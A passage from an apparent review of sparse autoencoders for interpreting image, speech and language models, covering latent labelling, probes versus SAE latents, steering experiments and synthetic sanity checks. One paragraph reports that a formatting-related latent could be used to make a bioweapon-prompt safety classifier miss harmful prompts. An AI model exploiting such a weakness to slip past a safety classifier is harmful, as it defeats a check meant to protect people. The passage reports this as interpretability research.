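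Steering also avoids a common mistake. A latent for branches may be most active on photographs of birds, and the standard method may then label it "bird". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active part of the image. When the top images had a coloured overlay on the active patches, the standard method gave animal labels to 125 latents that steering identified as background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in a second model. Most of the mistakes therefore came from how the images were presented. For that reason, and because the latents were selected for disagreement, these counts are not general error rates.

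Labels from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so the method may get better as language models do. Ferrando and colleagues also cite recent work that trains language models to describe their own internal representations. This training could extend to models that take images, though it needs additional supervision.

Labelling sound is harder because the describing model has to detect the right detail. Aparin and colleagues joined the frames on which a latent was active, cut the result into two-second clips, and gave these to a captioning model. GPT-4o mini then combined the captions into one label. This produced labels such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but a latent for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking".

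They attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. The clips may also contribute. Two seconds contain 100 frames, which may come from many separate moments, and splicing them removes the surrounding sounds that help a listener recognise a consonant.

Steering could help here as well. Some language models take in sound through an audio encoder, and researchers could steer that encoder while it processes silence. The language model would still need to be able to describe phonetic details, and a model trained on transcripts and general captions may not be.

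### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE for a concept that is already labelled. Aparin and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for SAE latents over linear probes on several classification tasks in language models. A probe's direction is fitted to the task, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels for the concept.

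The result for images is similar. Klotz and colleagues found that matched latents were much worse than linear probes at identifying attributes from CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs, whatever the SAE's type or dictionary size. The embeddings therefore contain information that individual latents do not isolate.

Some of this gap comes from the matching rule, which counts an attribute as present if any of the chosen latents is active. This works when two latents cover striped bellies on different kinds of bird, but not when one latent covers stripes and another covers bellies, because either alone would count as a striped belly. Klotz and colleagues give this second case as a reason for using several latents. A linear probe can handle it by giving each signal a moderate weight, so that it detects the attribute only when both are present.

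Larger dictionaries were not reliably better. Two of the four SAE types matched bird attributes best with 256 or 512 latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in CLIP's embeddings. With TopK, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A latent can thus track an attribute across a dataset by responding to something that usually accompanies it. These SAEs were trained only on bird photographs, so the fact that small dictionaries sometimes worked best is not evidence against superposition in CLIP as a whole.

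For speech, Aparin and colleagues kept only the most useful SAE latents, rebuilt the activations from them and trained a classifier on the result. About 10 to 150 of the 6,144 latents contained most of the information needed to tell male from female voices or clean from noisy recordings. Distinguishing five accents or five emotions took 500 to 3,000. Using all the latents did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. The SAE preserves the information, but information about accents and emotions is spread over so many latents that listing them would explain little. Removing a concept from speech takes even more latents than detecting it.

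SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know in advance what a classifier relies on. Aparin and colleagues describe work by Bricken and colleagues, who trained a classifier on SAE latents to recognise prompts about biological weapons. One latent for academic formatting counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless, and the researchers could use it to make the classifier miss harmful prompts. A linear probe might have had the same weakness without making it so easy to find.

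### Steering

Shi and colleagues point out that successful detection shows only that information is present. Supporting a stronger claim requires changing the feature and measuring what the network then does.

In language models, SAEs did poorly in early comparisons. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a method makes a model bring up a given concept while still answering the question fluently. Prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and SAE latents scored 0.165. Part of the problem was the choice of latents, because a latent that reliably detects a concept in the input does not necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) filtered out latents with little effect on the output and reported that steering improved two- to threefold. Tripling 0.165 would give about 0.5, still well below prompting's 0.894.

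Image encoders cannot follow a written instruction, so steering has less competition there. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector x as latent values z, change them to z′, decode, and then add back the original reconstruction error. With the dictionary directions as the columns of D, this simplifies to

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

The edit therefore changes only what the altered latents contribute, and the SAE's inaccuracy does not otherwise affect the model. Suppressing a latent for blue feathers in CLIP changed a classifier's answer for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a latent for sand changed the labels on the sandy part of a segmentation map to "earth, ground" and "water".

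The rest of the map hardly changed, which Stevens and colleagues take as a sign that the features are nearly independent. But if they suppress a latent by setting it to zero, this has no direct effect on patches where it was already inactive. Both cases are selected examples, with no success rates and no comparison with random directions. They show that precise edits are possible but not how often they work.

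Pach and colleagues extend the idea to LLaVA, which passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They set one latent to a chosen value on every image token and leave the language model unchanged. They report that this can make LLaVA's answers mention a concept absent from the picture or omit one that is present. This works, as Ferrando's labels do, because the language model has learned to use the encoder's activations.

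Results on image generators have also been encouraging. Cywiński and Deja (2025), cited by Aparin and colleagues, used SAEs to remove selected concepts from a generator without retraining it. However, Cassano and colleagues (2026) report artifacts in 43% to 61% of images after erasure in diffusion models, the most common type of image generator. A test that checks only whether the concept is gone would miss these artifacts.

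The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from speech. Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE latents, then shifted the 100 latents with the largest weights by a fixed amount each, in the direction that should make errors less likely. At normal strength, the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classified as containing speech fell from 37% to 11%, averaged over three datasets. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.2% to 5.5%.

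At triple strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%. A recogniser that wrote nothing would have an error rate of 100%, so Whisper may have treated most speech as silence. The useful range of strengths is evidently narrow, which fits the Minkowski hypothesis but also fits other explanations.

A baseline steering vector reduced false detections to about 0.22, with a word error rate of 5.3%. The SAE did better at its normal strength, but the two methods used different recordings and strengths, and a stronger baseline might have matched it.

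The experiment also reveals little about individual latents. If s lists the shifts and α is their strength, decoding gives

D(z + αs) + b = (Dz + b) + αDs

where b is the SAE's offset. The last term is the same for every frame, so shifting 100 latents amounts to adding one fixed vector to the reconstructed activations. It could work even if none of the 100 latents had a clear meaning. Suppressing the blue-feathers latent is a more specific test, because the size of the change depends on how active that latent was.

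### Which failures depend on the modality

Problems specific to one kind of data affect labelling most. Objects and their backgrounds appear together in photographs, so a description based on the images that activate a feature most strongly can name the wrong one. Sound has to be described from very short frames, and captioning models often miss phonetic detail. In models that combine images and text, one concept can be split by modality and get two labels.

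Labels are easier to test on images, because image generators can now change one property of a photograph and leave most others alone. Speech synthesis could provide similar comparisons, such as the same sentence in two accents. But an accent alters timing and pitch as well as individual sounds, so it would be harder to say only one property had changed. Text is easy to edit, but replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole passage.

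Other failures come from the SAE and should appear with any kind of data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0. In one version, some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on only about one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

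An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss rare features, because those features contribute so little to reconstruction. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. Feature frequencies are probably most uneven in text, so an SAE for a language model may miss more features than one for the early layers of an image model, even if both explain the same share of the variance.

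More even feature frequencies would not solve the problem. When every feature was equally common, the same three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK is not reliable either, since Choi and colleagues' TopK SAE found hardly any of the directions in their own artificial data. The choice of SAE can therefore matter more than the modality, and explained variance does not show when the choice is wrong.
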